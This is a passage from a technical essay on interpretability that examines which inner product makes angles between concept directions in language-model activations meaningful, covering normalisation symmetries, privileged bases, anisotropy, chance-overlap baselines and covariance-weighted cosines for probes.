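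Suppose a layer with weights $W$ reads the normalised activation, and we apply the whitening matrix from the example, $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/3, 1)$, to every activation. We want new weights $W'$ that keep the layer's output the same. The activations $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ normalise to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both before and after the change (leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$), so $W'$ must equal $W$. But the activation $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, which normalises to a different direction, so the layer's output changes. No choice of weights therefore keeps the output the same for all three activations.

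A rotation causes no such trouble, because it preserves every length. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, describes the resulting symmetry. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream applies a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it applies the inverse, the transformer computes exactly the same function. Up to a uniform change of scale, which affects no angle, rotations and reflections are the only linear changes that preserve length.

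Older models often use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied after a fixed centring matrix, with the remaining pieces absorbed into neighbouring layers. LayerNorm therefore uses Euclidean length but ignores the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

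In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are left in the normalisation layers, most rotations are no longer allowed, because they mix coordinates with different gains. If no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation layer, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates are allowed. Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. If the gains are folded into the next weight matrix, all rotations are allowed again.

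Sweeney checked the symmetry numerically. Allowed relabellings changed the output scores of seven architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B, by at most 0.00013. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and so does not have this symmetry, and flipping signs independently changed its output scores by about 106.

Rotations, reorderings and sign flips all preserve dot products, so the Euclidean angle between two displacements in the residual stream is the same in every version of the model that this symmetry allows. The angle is therefore a property of the model rather than of a particular choice of weights, which answers the non-identifiability argument for the residual stream.

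Readouts taken from the model's own weights are an exception. A normalisation layer applies its gains after dividing by length, so doubling one coordinate's gain and halving that coordinate in every readout vector applied to the result leaves the output unchanged. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, doing this at the last normalisation layer changes the Euclidean angles between unembedding vectors but not the architecture or the predictions. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to multiply the gains into the unembedding vectors before measuring these angles.

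The symmetry also fails to single out the Euclidean angle. Replace every activation by $Ah$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. For two displacements $u$ and $v$,

$$(Au)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Av) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v .$$

The covariance-weighted angle stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, as long as the covariance is recomputed in the new coordinates. It is therefore at least as well defined as the Euclidean angle, so being well defined is not a reason to choose one over the other.

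### Optimisers and the privileged basis

Weight decay is another way that training depends on the choice of coordinates. It pulls each weight towards zero, which under plain gradient descent amounts to a penalty on the sum of squared weights, the squared Euclidean length of the weight vector. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights. The pairs 4 and 1, and 2 and 2, give the same output, but their squares sum to 17 and 8, so weight decay favours the second pair. Changing coordinates by a general matrix $A$ changes this kind of penalty, but a rotation does not.

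Adam, a widely used optimiser, also depends on the individual coordinates, because it scales each weight's updates using running statistics for that weight. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a thought experiment in which we rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate back. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

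There is good evidence that the residual stream develops a privileged basis in trained transformers, meaning that its coordinates become special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values. The paper also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look Gaussian. The measured kurtosis was far higher than 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it back to almost exactly 3.

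They then looked for the cause:

- Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all rotated coordinates alike left the heavy tails in place, so the normalisation layers were not responsible.
- Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so it did not depend on rounding errors in particular coordinates.
- Training with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers worked as well as normal training. The heavy tails then appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed and not in those of the residual stream.

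Elhage and colleagues suspect that Adam causes the alignment but do not claim to have proved it. The experiments also suggest that the alignment is a side effect of training, since models without it in the residual stream performed just as well.

A privileged basis does not single out one inner product. It picks out a set of axes, but those axes are perpendicular under every diagonal $G$, including $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$. It gives no reason to weight the axes equally and, if anything, is a reason for caution about doing so, because a few of the privileged coordinates can be large enough to dominate a Euclidean cosine. The next section covers this problem.

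### Training may make Euclidean angles meaningful

The best argument for using Euclidean angles between concepts comes from training dynamics. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why unrelated concepts often look nearly orthogonal under the dot product even though the training objective does not single it out. They analyse a simplified setting in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token, and each context fixes the values of some of those concepts. The model learns one vector per context and one per token, as in the softmax formula above.

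They first prove that, if the model has learned the right probabilities and two concepts are unrelated in the data, the difference between token vectors for one concept is orthogonal to the difference between context vectors for the other. This result holds under any reparameterisation because it concerns the product of a token difference and a context difference. They then show that gradient descent, on a simplified part of the problem and from a suitable starting point, turns the token and context directions for the same concept towards each other. If these two directions coincide, the token directions for unrelated concepts must be orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

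The Euclidean inner product comes from gradient descent. Changing coordinates with $A$ leaves the loss unchanged, but a gradient step in the new coordinates differs from one in the original coordinates.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the token and context directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.97 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues found that token directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2. Context directions from translated sentences aligned best with the token directions for the matching concepts, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

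This supports using Euclidean angles, since it connects orthogonality to a statistical fact about the concepts. But the argument needs the token and context directions to match, and Jiang and colleagues note that this can fail in real models. More seriously, when their simulated model had enough dimensions, it also learned nearly orthogonal directions for concepts that did depend on each other. An angle near 90° is then weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated, though a small angle might still be informative.

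### Does a Euclidean length justify a Euclidean angle?

Normalisation does give the dot product between two concept displacements some effect on the model. If a layer adds $u$ and $v$ to an activation $h$ that is perpendicular to both, the squared length becomes

$$\|h\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 + 2\,u^\top v .$$

The last term depends on the Euclidean angle between $u$ and $v$, and the normalisation layer divides the whole activation by the resulting length. Suppose $h$ has length 100 and is perpendicular to $u$ and $v$, which each have length 10. The total length is about 101.0 if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and about 102.0 if they are parallel, so the angle changes the scale of every feature in the normalised activation by about 1%. This is little evidence of whether the same parts of the model process the two concepts. That depends on which weights act on $u$ and $v$, and products of weights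 with displacements don't depend on the inner product.

Papers that use cosine similarity do not always justify it by normalisation. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) searches for the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It adds each candidate direction to activations from harmless prompts and removes it from activations from harmful ones, then chooses the candidate that gives the altered activations the highest cosine similarity to the unaltered activations of the opposite kind. *COSMIC* gives three reasons for using cosine: earlier work on representations uses it, it captures direction and not magnitude, and it does not require a choice between a linear structure and an affine one, in which concepts are offset from the origin.

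None of these reasons favours the dot product over another inner product, since every inner product has a cosine that ignores magnitude. The third reason is also doubtful for cosines between whole activations, which depend on the origin. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but adding $(10, 10)$ to both leaves them about 5° apart. COSMIC steers models about as well as earlier methods, which shows that the Euclidean cosine is good enough to rank candidate directions within one model, but this is easier than measuring how related two concepts are.

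### An inner product for each context

It is possible to derive an inner product from the model's predictions if it can vary with the context. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, see little reason to expect a flat or Euclidean geometry, and propose to call two final activations close when they lead to similar next-token probabilities. They measure similarity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a small displacement $\delta$ from $\lambda$, the divergence is approximately

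$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\;\delta ,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives to their tokens in that context. The matrix $A$ from the non-identifiability argument changes $\delta$ and the covariance in ways that cancel, so this measure does not depend on how the model is written down.

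They tested the idea by steering Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. They moved the final activation in small steps, using this covariance to convert the probe vector, which is a readout, into a displacement, and compared this with adding the probe vector directly. Both methods produced the target concept, but the covariance method changed the probabilities of unrelated outputs less. Direct addition sometimes also worked well, especially with a difference-of-means vector. The experiments cover only the layer that feeds the softmax, so they do not show which geometry suits the middle layers.

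In this geometry, the angle between two concepts depends on the context. If a context makes only "father" and "uncle" likely, the covariance has almost no variance along the direction from "father" to "mother", so a displacement along it can have nearly zero length in that context and a substantial length in another. Park, Nief and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to the covariance to keep their calculations stable, which adds a small Euclidean term to the inner product. Getting a single angle requires averaging over contexts in some way, and the result depends on which contexts are included.

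## What do a few high-variance dimensions do to Euclidean angles?

In many language models, a few directions contribute most of the dot product between any two activations, so the cosine between them can be close to 1 even when the texts are unrelated. This affects concept subspaces only partly, to a degree that depends on how the researcher built them. High-variance directions can still make unrelated subspaces look related, and raise the overlap that two subspaces have by chance.

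### Offset, large coordinates and a steep spectrum

Papers use the word anisotropy for at least three properties of activations, any of which can occur without the others:

- A shared offset means that the average activation $\mu$ lies far from the origin compared with the spread around it. The average cosine between two independently drawn activations is then roughly $\|\mu\|^2 / (\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance. An average cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a squared offset about 99 times the total variance.
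- A rogue dimension is a single coordinate so large that it dominates cosine similarity. Its mean may be large, or its variance, or both.
- A steep covariance spectrum means that a few directions hold most of the variance. These directions need not line up with the coordinate axes.

The common remedies differ in what they remove:

| | Centring | Standardising each coordinate | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
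| Shared offset | removes it | removes it | removes it |
| Coordinate with a large mean | removes it | removes it | removes it |
| Coordinate with a large variance | leaves it | removes it | removes it |
| Steep spectrum along oblique directions | leaves it | mostly leaves it | removes it |

Centring subtracts $\mu$ from every activation. This moves the origin but doesn't change the inner product, so the angle between two displacements stays the same. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which for displacements is equivalent to using $G = \mathrm{diag}(1/\sigma_i^2)$. Whitening, as the table uses the word, includes centring and corresponds to $G = \Sigma^{-1}$, discussed in the next section.

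Standardising can fail, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose each coordinate has variance 50.5 and their covariance is 49.5, so that the variance is 100 along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ and 1 along $(1, -1)$. The displacements $(6, 4)$ and $(4, 6)$ are 22.6° apart. Standardising divides both coordinates by the same number, so it doesn't change the angle. Whitening changes the angle to 126.9°, so the lines through the two displacements are 53.1° apart.

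### Rogue dimensions in early transformers

The best-known study of rogue dimensions is by Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*. They started from the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles to find what share of the average cosine each coordinate contributes. They did this for every layer of four transformers with 768 coordinates each (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), and for two older models, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. For each transformer, the table lists the layer with the highest average cosine.

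| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% |

In the final layer of XLNet, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

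A coordinate can contribute a large share of the average cosine without making the cosine uninformative. If its value is large but nearly constant, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, so the other coordinates still determine which pairs are more similar. A coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance would leave the average low but control the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained 5% of the variation in layer 11 of BERT and 3% in the final layer of XLNet. In the final layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. For Word2Vec, they still explained 99% with five removed.

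They then tested whether standardising makes cosines agree better with human judgements. They used ratings of how similar or related two words are, covering 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over 200 to 500 sentences containing it, then correlated the cosines between words with the ratings. Standardising improved the agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Before standardising, agreement was much worse in the last layers than in the middle ones. Afterwards, it was about as good or better in the last layers.

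Subtracting only the mean also gave large gains in most models, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates have exceptionally high variance as well as a large mean. Removing the top seven principal components generally worked too, except in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, but the result depended heavily on the number removed.

This is good evidence for standardising, because the human ratings were not used to choose the weights. But it comes from word vectors in models from 2018 and 2019, and most interpretability work now measures angles between concept directions in much larger models.

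### Where large coordinates come from, and whether they matter

There are several proposed causes, and they probably don't exclude each other. One is token frequency, which *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) relays as the disproportionate influence of rare tokens. Training with a softmax pushes the vector of every token that did not occur away from the current context vector. Rare tokens seldom get the opposite push, so their vectors drift in a common direction. Timkey and van Schijndel also mention work that attributes the effect to the scaling factors in layer normalisation, and other work that attributes it to positional embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's position in the text. More recent proposals include the dynamics of self-attention and the Adam optimiser, which Elhage and colleagues also suspected of producing the privileged basis.

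Massive activations are an extreme case, in which a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens. The rogue dimensions reported in 2021 were somewhat similar, since in all four transformers they responded strongly to full stops, to the first position of the input, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two tokens in the first position was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were.

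Discarding such coordinates would be safe if they had no function, and Timkey and van Schijndel found partial evidence that they have none. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine had almost no effect. In BERT, a coordinate's contribution to the cosine matched its effect on predictions more closely. Across the models, zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

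Other work treats outliers as useful. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) proposes using massive activations as interpretable controls for language models, and it cites an earlier paper titled *Outlier dimensions encode task specific knowledge*. Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) found that making a model less isotropic during fine-tuning can improve its performance. A remedy that shrinks a large coordinate may therefore also reduce information about the concept, which has to be checked for each model and concept.

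### Measurements on current models

The largest recent comparison is by Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They gave 21 base models the same sentences in ten languages and recorded two diagnostics. The average cosine between 5,000 random pairs of hidden states mainly reflects the shared offset. The number of principal components that hold 98% of the variance reflects the spectrum. Their results for six of the models show that the two can come apart:

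| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine and the same number of coordinates, 4,096, but OPT's variance is spread over most of the space, while nearly all of Qwen3's lies in a plane. Centring would make OPT much closer to isotropic but leave Qwen3 about as lopsided as before. Average cosine, the measure of anisotropy that papers report most often, doesn't capture this difference.

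A few extreme tokens can produce a spectrum like Qwen3's. Suppose one token in 25 has the value 1,000 in some coordinate, all other tokens have 0 there, and the remaining 4,095 coordinates each have variance 1. The extreme coordinate then has variance 38,400, over nine times that of the others combined. This variance is irrelevant to concept subspaces built from the last token of each prompt if that token is never extreme. It is therefore important to compute $\Sigma$ over the same kind of tokens as the subspaces.

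Holmström and colleagues also describe a case where a steep spectrum changed a conclusion. One published measure of how far a model shares its representations between languages projects activations onto the components that hold 98% of the variance, then counts the tokens that fit another language better than their own. XGLM, a multilingual model, scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT. But when they fine-tuned each model on English data and tested it on other languages, XGLM averaged 0.55 against 0.41 for OPT, close to BLOOM-7.1B at 0.60. XGLM scored high on a measure based on nearest neighbours in the full space, which was the only one of the four measures they compared that predicted transfer after they controlled for model size and family. They traced the disagreement between these two measures to the spectrum, and showed that in the anisotropic models much of the information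 about a text's language lies outside the top components.

The average cosine can differ as much between two kinds of vector from one model as between models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a language model that uses a running state instead of attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, so by the formula for a shared offset their spread was about 1% of the offset's length. The averaged token outputs of the same model had an average cosine of 0.453. The cosine also varies with depth. In the Llama models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* examined, the cosine between words rose sharply at the second layer, fell again, stayed fairly stable in the middle layers and mostly rose towards the end.

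### From token vectors to concept subspaces

All of these measurements compare whole activations. Subtracting one class mean from another cancels the offset they share, so an average cosine of 0.99 between activations is no reason to distrust the angle between two differences of means.

The mean activation $\mu$ affects the principal components of uncentred activations, which are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance. When $\|\mu\|^2$ is much larger than the largest variance, the first component points almost exactly along $\mu$. If a researcher builds two concept subspaces this way from the same layer, each contains a vector close to $\mu$, so their first principal angle is close to 0° even if the concepts are unrelated.

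A small calculation shows how one shared coordinate does this. Take five coordinates, and let

- $A$ have the basis $(m, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$,
- $B$ have the basis $(m, 0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$.

The last four coordinates carry the concepts, and the subspaces use different ones. The first coordinate is a large one that has leaked into both. After scaling the basis vectors to length one,

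$$Q_A^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{m^2}{1 + m^2} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $m = 0$, both principal angles are 90°. The first angle falls to 60° for $m = 1$, to 25.8° for $m = 3$ and to 8.1° for $m = 10$, while the second stays at 90°. The average cosine rises from 0 to almost 0.5, which is about the value for two planes that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal.

Sampling noise can cause such a leak even in a difference of means. Suppose each concept moves activations by 1 unit along its own axis, and an unrelated coordinate has a standard deviation of 30. With 200 texts in each class, the difference of means in that coordinate has a standard error of $30\sqrt{2/200} = 3$. Two unrelated concepts would then typically have $m$ around 3, up to sign, which puts their directions roughly 26° apart. With 20,000 texts per class, $m$ would fall to around 0.3 and the angle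 would rise to about 85°.

Standardising gives nearly the same result with the original 200 texts, because dividing the large coordinate by 30 reduces $m$ to 0.1 and gives an angle of 89.4°. Paired prompts that differ only in the concept also help if the large coordinate has the same value in both prompts. Noise in several large coordinates can also make two estimates of the same concept look unrelated, because each estimate picks up a different random mixture of those coordinates.

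*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) may contain a real example. It builds a table of cosine-based distances between emotions for each of twelve small models, then correlates the tables. The table for the base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven, including 0.19 with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The paper treats this as a measurement failure in which high anisotropy leaves the cosines dominated by noise. Uniformly low correlations fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that really arranges emotions differently. Recomputing the tables after centring or standardising would help distinguish the two explanations.

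How often large coordinates appear in concept subspaces also depends on the concepts' directions. A later section covers evidence that concept directions tend to avoid the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary most, which would make the worst cases rarer.

### Chance overlap when directions have unequal weight

High-variance directions also change what counts as a surprising overlap. The usual baseline is that two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/d$. To find the equivalent under an inner product $G$, let $u$ and $v$ be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance $I$. Since $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = I$ and $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = I$,

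$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top G v)^2\big] &= \mathbb{E}\big[u^\top G^2 u\big] = \mathrm{tr}(G^2), \\
\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top G u\big] &= \mathrm{tr}(G).
\end{aligned}$$

Dividing the first average by the square of the second gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos_G^2(u, v)\big] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2} = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(G^2)}.$$

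The effective dimension $D$ equals $d$ when $G$ is a multiple of the identity and falls towards 1 as the weight concentrates on one direction. The formula is a ratio of averages rather than an average of ratios, so it overstates the chance level when one direction dominates. If one direction among thousands has half the weight, the formula gives 0.25, while the true value is about 0.12.

*Functional Subspace* reports a spectrum with 40 to 90% of the variance in thirty components, which gives a rough size for the effect when $G = \Sigma$, the weighting for readout directions. If the thirty components shared their part of the variance equally, $D$ would be about 185 at 40% and 37 at 90%, and an unequal split would make it smaller. The average squared cosine between random readouts would therefore be at least 0.005 at 40% and 0.027 at 90%, compared with 0.0002 under the dot product.

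Euclidean angles between displacements have the same problem. If $u$ and $v$ have covariance $C$ instead of $I$, the derivation gives the same result with $GC$ in place of $G$. Two random displacements that vary the way activations do have $C = \Sigma$. Under the dot product, their chance level is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2$, the same as for isotropic readouts weighted by $\Sigma$. Under $G = \Sigma^{-1}$, $GC = I$ and the chance level is $1/d$ again. So for Euclidean angles between concepts built from activations, the usual baseline of random subspaces drawn evenly from the whole space, which Feucht and colleagues used for months and weekdays, is too low. Drawing the random vectors with covariance $\Sigma$ would be a fairer test.

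*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measures a raised chance level of this kind in a Llama model with 4,096 coordinates. The vectors that a single layer adds to the residual stream are concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. To determine how negative a cosine between the contributions of two adjacent layers must be to be meaningful, the paper reports cosines between contributions on different tokens. Their mean was −0.004, which rules out a large shared offset, and their standard deviation was 0.033, compared with 0.016 for isotropic vectors. The average squared cosine was more than four times the isotropic value, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 900.

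For subspaces, a practical approach is to simulate the baseline, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wanted to know whether several attention heads in one layer that attend to the previous token read from the same part of the residual stream. They summarised what each head reads by a matrix built from its weights, treated the matrices as long vectors and took the cosine between them. When every direction a head reads has equal strength, this cosine equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles.

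They compared the heads with random weight matrices in two ways. Without any weighting, the expected similarity of two random heads is

$$\frac{d_\text{head}}{d_\text{model} + d_\text{head} + 1} = \frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.143,$$

and a simulation of 1,000 random pairs gave the same number. But the model doesn't use all directions equally, so they also scaled each principal axis of the centred activations by how much the data varies along it. This is the $\Sigma$ weighting for readouts. There is no exact formula for the baseline in this case, and they passed the random matrices through the same scaling to simulate it. They did so because uneven data can raise the overlap of matrices that have nothing in common.

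Repeating their derivation with the weighting included gives an approximate formula, in which the effective dimension replaces $d_\text{model}$:

$$\frac{d_\text{head}}{D + d_\text{head} + 1}.$$

If $D$ were 100, two random heads would have a similarity of 0.56. The heads' read subspaces were about as similar as the weighted baseline for random subspaces, or slightly less, and their write subspaces were about as similar or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues cautiously conclude that the heads mostly carry different information. The same similarities could have looked like strong sharing if compared with the unweighted baseline of 0.143.

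### A fitted inner product that centres angles at 90°

The same reasoning applies to a recent argument for replacing the dot product. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that activations are sparse combinations of basic directions, called atoms, and that the right inner product makes atoms orthogonal. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix $D_a$, this gives $G = (D_a D_a^\top)^{-1}$, the same construction that can make any two non-overlapping subspaces orthogonal. Because there are far more atoms than dimensions, the atoms can only be approximately orthogonal.

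To support the proposal, they compared angles under the dot product and under an estimate of their inner product. They took the names of 128 random entities from Wikidata, a public database, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They did this at many layers of GPT2-Large, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Under the dot product, the angles between pairs of entities clustered away from 90° in every model. For the fitted inner product, they collected 100,000 activations $k$ from Wikipedia text at each layer and set

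$$G = \big(\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]\big)^{-1}.$$

Under this $G$, the angles clustered near 90° at every layer. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that their inner product removes a directional bias and captures the geometry better.

The fit itself explains most of this result. Let $M = \mathbb{E}[kk^\top] = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$, and let $x$ and $y$ be independent activations from the same distribution. The average of $x^\top M^{-1} y$ is $\mu^\top M^{-1}\mu$, which is less than 1, and the average squared length $x^\top M^{-1} x$ is $\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M) = d$. The average cosine is therefore at most about $1/d$, or 0.0002 for Llama's 4,096 coordinates, however large the offset $\mu$ is. The typical size of a cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.016, so most pairs are within a degree or two of 90°. This is not quite guaranteed in the experiment, because isolated entity names are distributed differently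 from running Wikipedia text. But the formula would produce a centre near 90° even for activations with no meaningful structure.

The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of a new inner product from that of a new origin. The matrix $M$ includes the offset $\mu$, so inverting it both removes the offset and flattens the spectrum. Centring the 128 activations and keeping the dot product would also have put the average cosine near zero, since centred vectors in a sample of $n$ have an average pairwise dot product of $-1/(n-1)$ times their average squared length. The experiment also measures whole activations, which contain the offset that a difference of means cancels.

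Hu and colleagues also found that the pairs with the highest similarity under the fitted inner product were still mostly semantically related. This finding is more informative because the fit does not force it. But they don't score either inner product against an outside standard, such as the human ratings Timkey and van Schijndel used, so it remains open whether the fitted angles track relatedness better than centred Euclidean ones.

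## What does weighting by the activation covariance measure?

Weighting by the activation covariance makes the cosine of an angle a correlation. Under $G = \Sigma$, the cosine between two readout directions is the correlation between their scores. Under $G = \Sigma^{-1}$, the cosine between two displacement directions is the correlation between the best linear detectors for those displacements. Both cosines depend on the inputs used to compute $\Sigma$. Estimating the cosine between displacements also takes much more data, because it requires the inverse of $\Sigma$.

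### From Mahalanobis distance to two weightings

The Mahalanobis distance describes how unusual a point is relative to a cloud of data. For an activation $h$ and a cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$\sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)} .$$

Suppose $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. An activation 10 units from the mean along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from the mean, and an activation 10 units away along the second has a distance of 10, because the distance is measured in standard deviations.

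Since $h - \mu$ is a displacement, the formula also gives a length to any other displacement $u$. To see what this length means, consider a readout $w$. Its scores $w^\top h$ have standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, and adding $u$ to an activation changes its score by $w^\top u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied after whitening,

$$\max_{w \neq 0} \frac{|w^\top u|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}} = \sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u} .$$

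The Mahalanobis length of a displacement $u$ is the largest number of standard deviations by which $u$ can move any linear score. The natural length of a readout $w$, $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, is the standard deviation of its score. Lengths therefore use $\Sigma^{-1}$ for displacements and $\Sigma$ for readouts.

The name "Mahalanobis cosine" is used for weighting by either $\Sigma$ or $\Sigma^{-1}$. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use $\Sigma$ because they compare probe weights, and they note that Mahalanobis distance uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead. They trace the name to a 2003 face-recognition system that compared data points in whitened coordinates, which corresponds to weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$.

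### Readout angles are correlations between scores

The covariance between the scores $w_A^\top h$ and $w_B^\top h$ is $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} = \mathrm{corr}(w_A^\top h,\; w_B^\top h) .$$

The covariance-weighted cosine can differ from the Euclidean cosine even in sign. For probes $w_A = (1, 5)$ and $w_B = (1, -5)$ with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, the dot product is $1 - 25 = -24$ and each squared length is 26, so the Euclidean cosine is $-0.92$ and the probes look almost opposite. Under $\Sigma$, the inner product is $100 - 25 = 75$ and each squared length is 125, so the probes' scores have a correlation of $+0.6$. The correlation is positive because the probes have large weights of opposite sign on the second coordinate,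 but the first coordinate, where their weights match, accounts for 80% of the variance of each score.

Two probes can also look related under the dot product even when their scores are uncorrelated. Suppose an activation has coordinates $s_A + n$, $n$ and $s_B + n$, where the signals $s_A$ and $s_B$ and the noise $n$ are uncorrelated. The readout $(1, -1, 0)$ recovers $s_A$ exactly, and $(0, -1, 1)$ recovers $s_B$ exactly. The Euclidean angle between these readouts is 60° because both subtract the same noise, but their angle under $\Sigma$ is 90°.

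High-dimensional probes have a further problem. Linear regression without regularisation gives each principal direction $v$ of the activations the weight

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activation's coordinate along $v$ and the target, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses these two quantities to explain why such probes find directions that are unfaithful under intervention. They also explain why Euclidean angles between probes can be noisy. If two directions have the same correlation with the target but standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the low-variance direction gets 100 times the weight. It then contributes 10,000 times as much to the probe's squared Euclidean length. Under $\Sigma$ the two directions contribute equally.

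*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar reason for weighting by $\Sigma$ when comparing truthfulness probes. The Llama-3.3-70B activations it studies have 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100. Thousands of low-variance directions can therefore add noise to a Euclidean cosine while hardly affecting the probes' classifications.

### Probes and their activation patterns

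Multiplying a readout $w$ by the activation covariance $\Sigma$ converts it into a displacement, $a = \Sigma w$, which is the probe's activation pattern. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate of the activation and the probe's score, so the pattern describes how activations change, on average, as the score rises.

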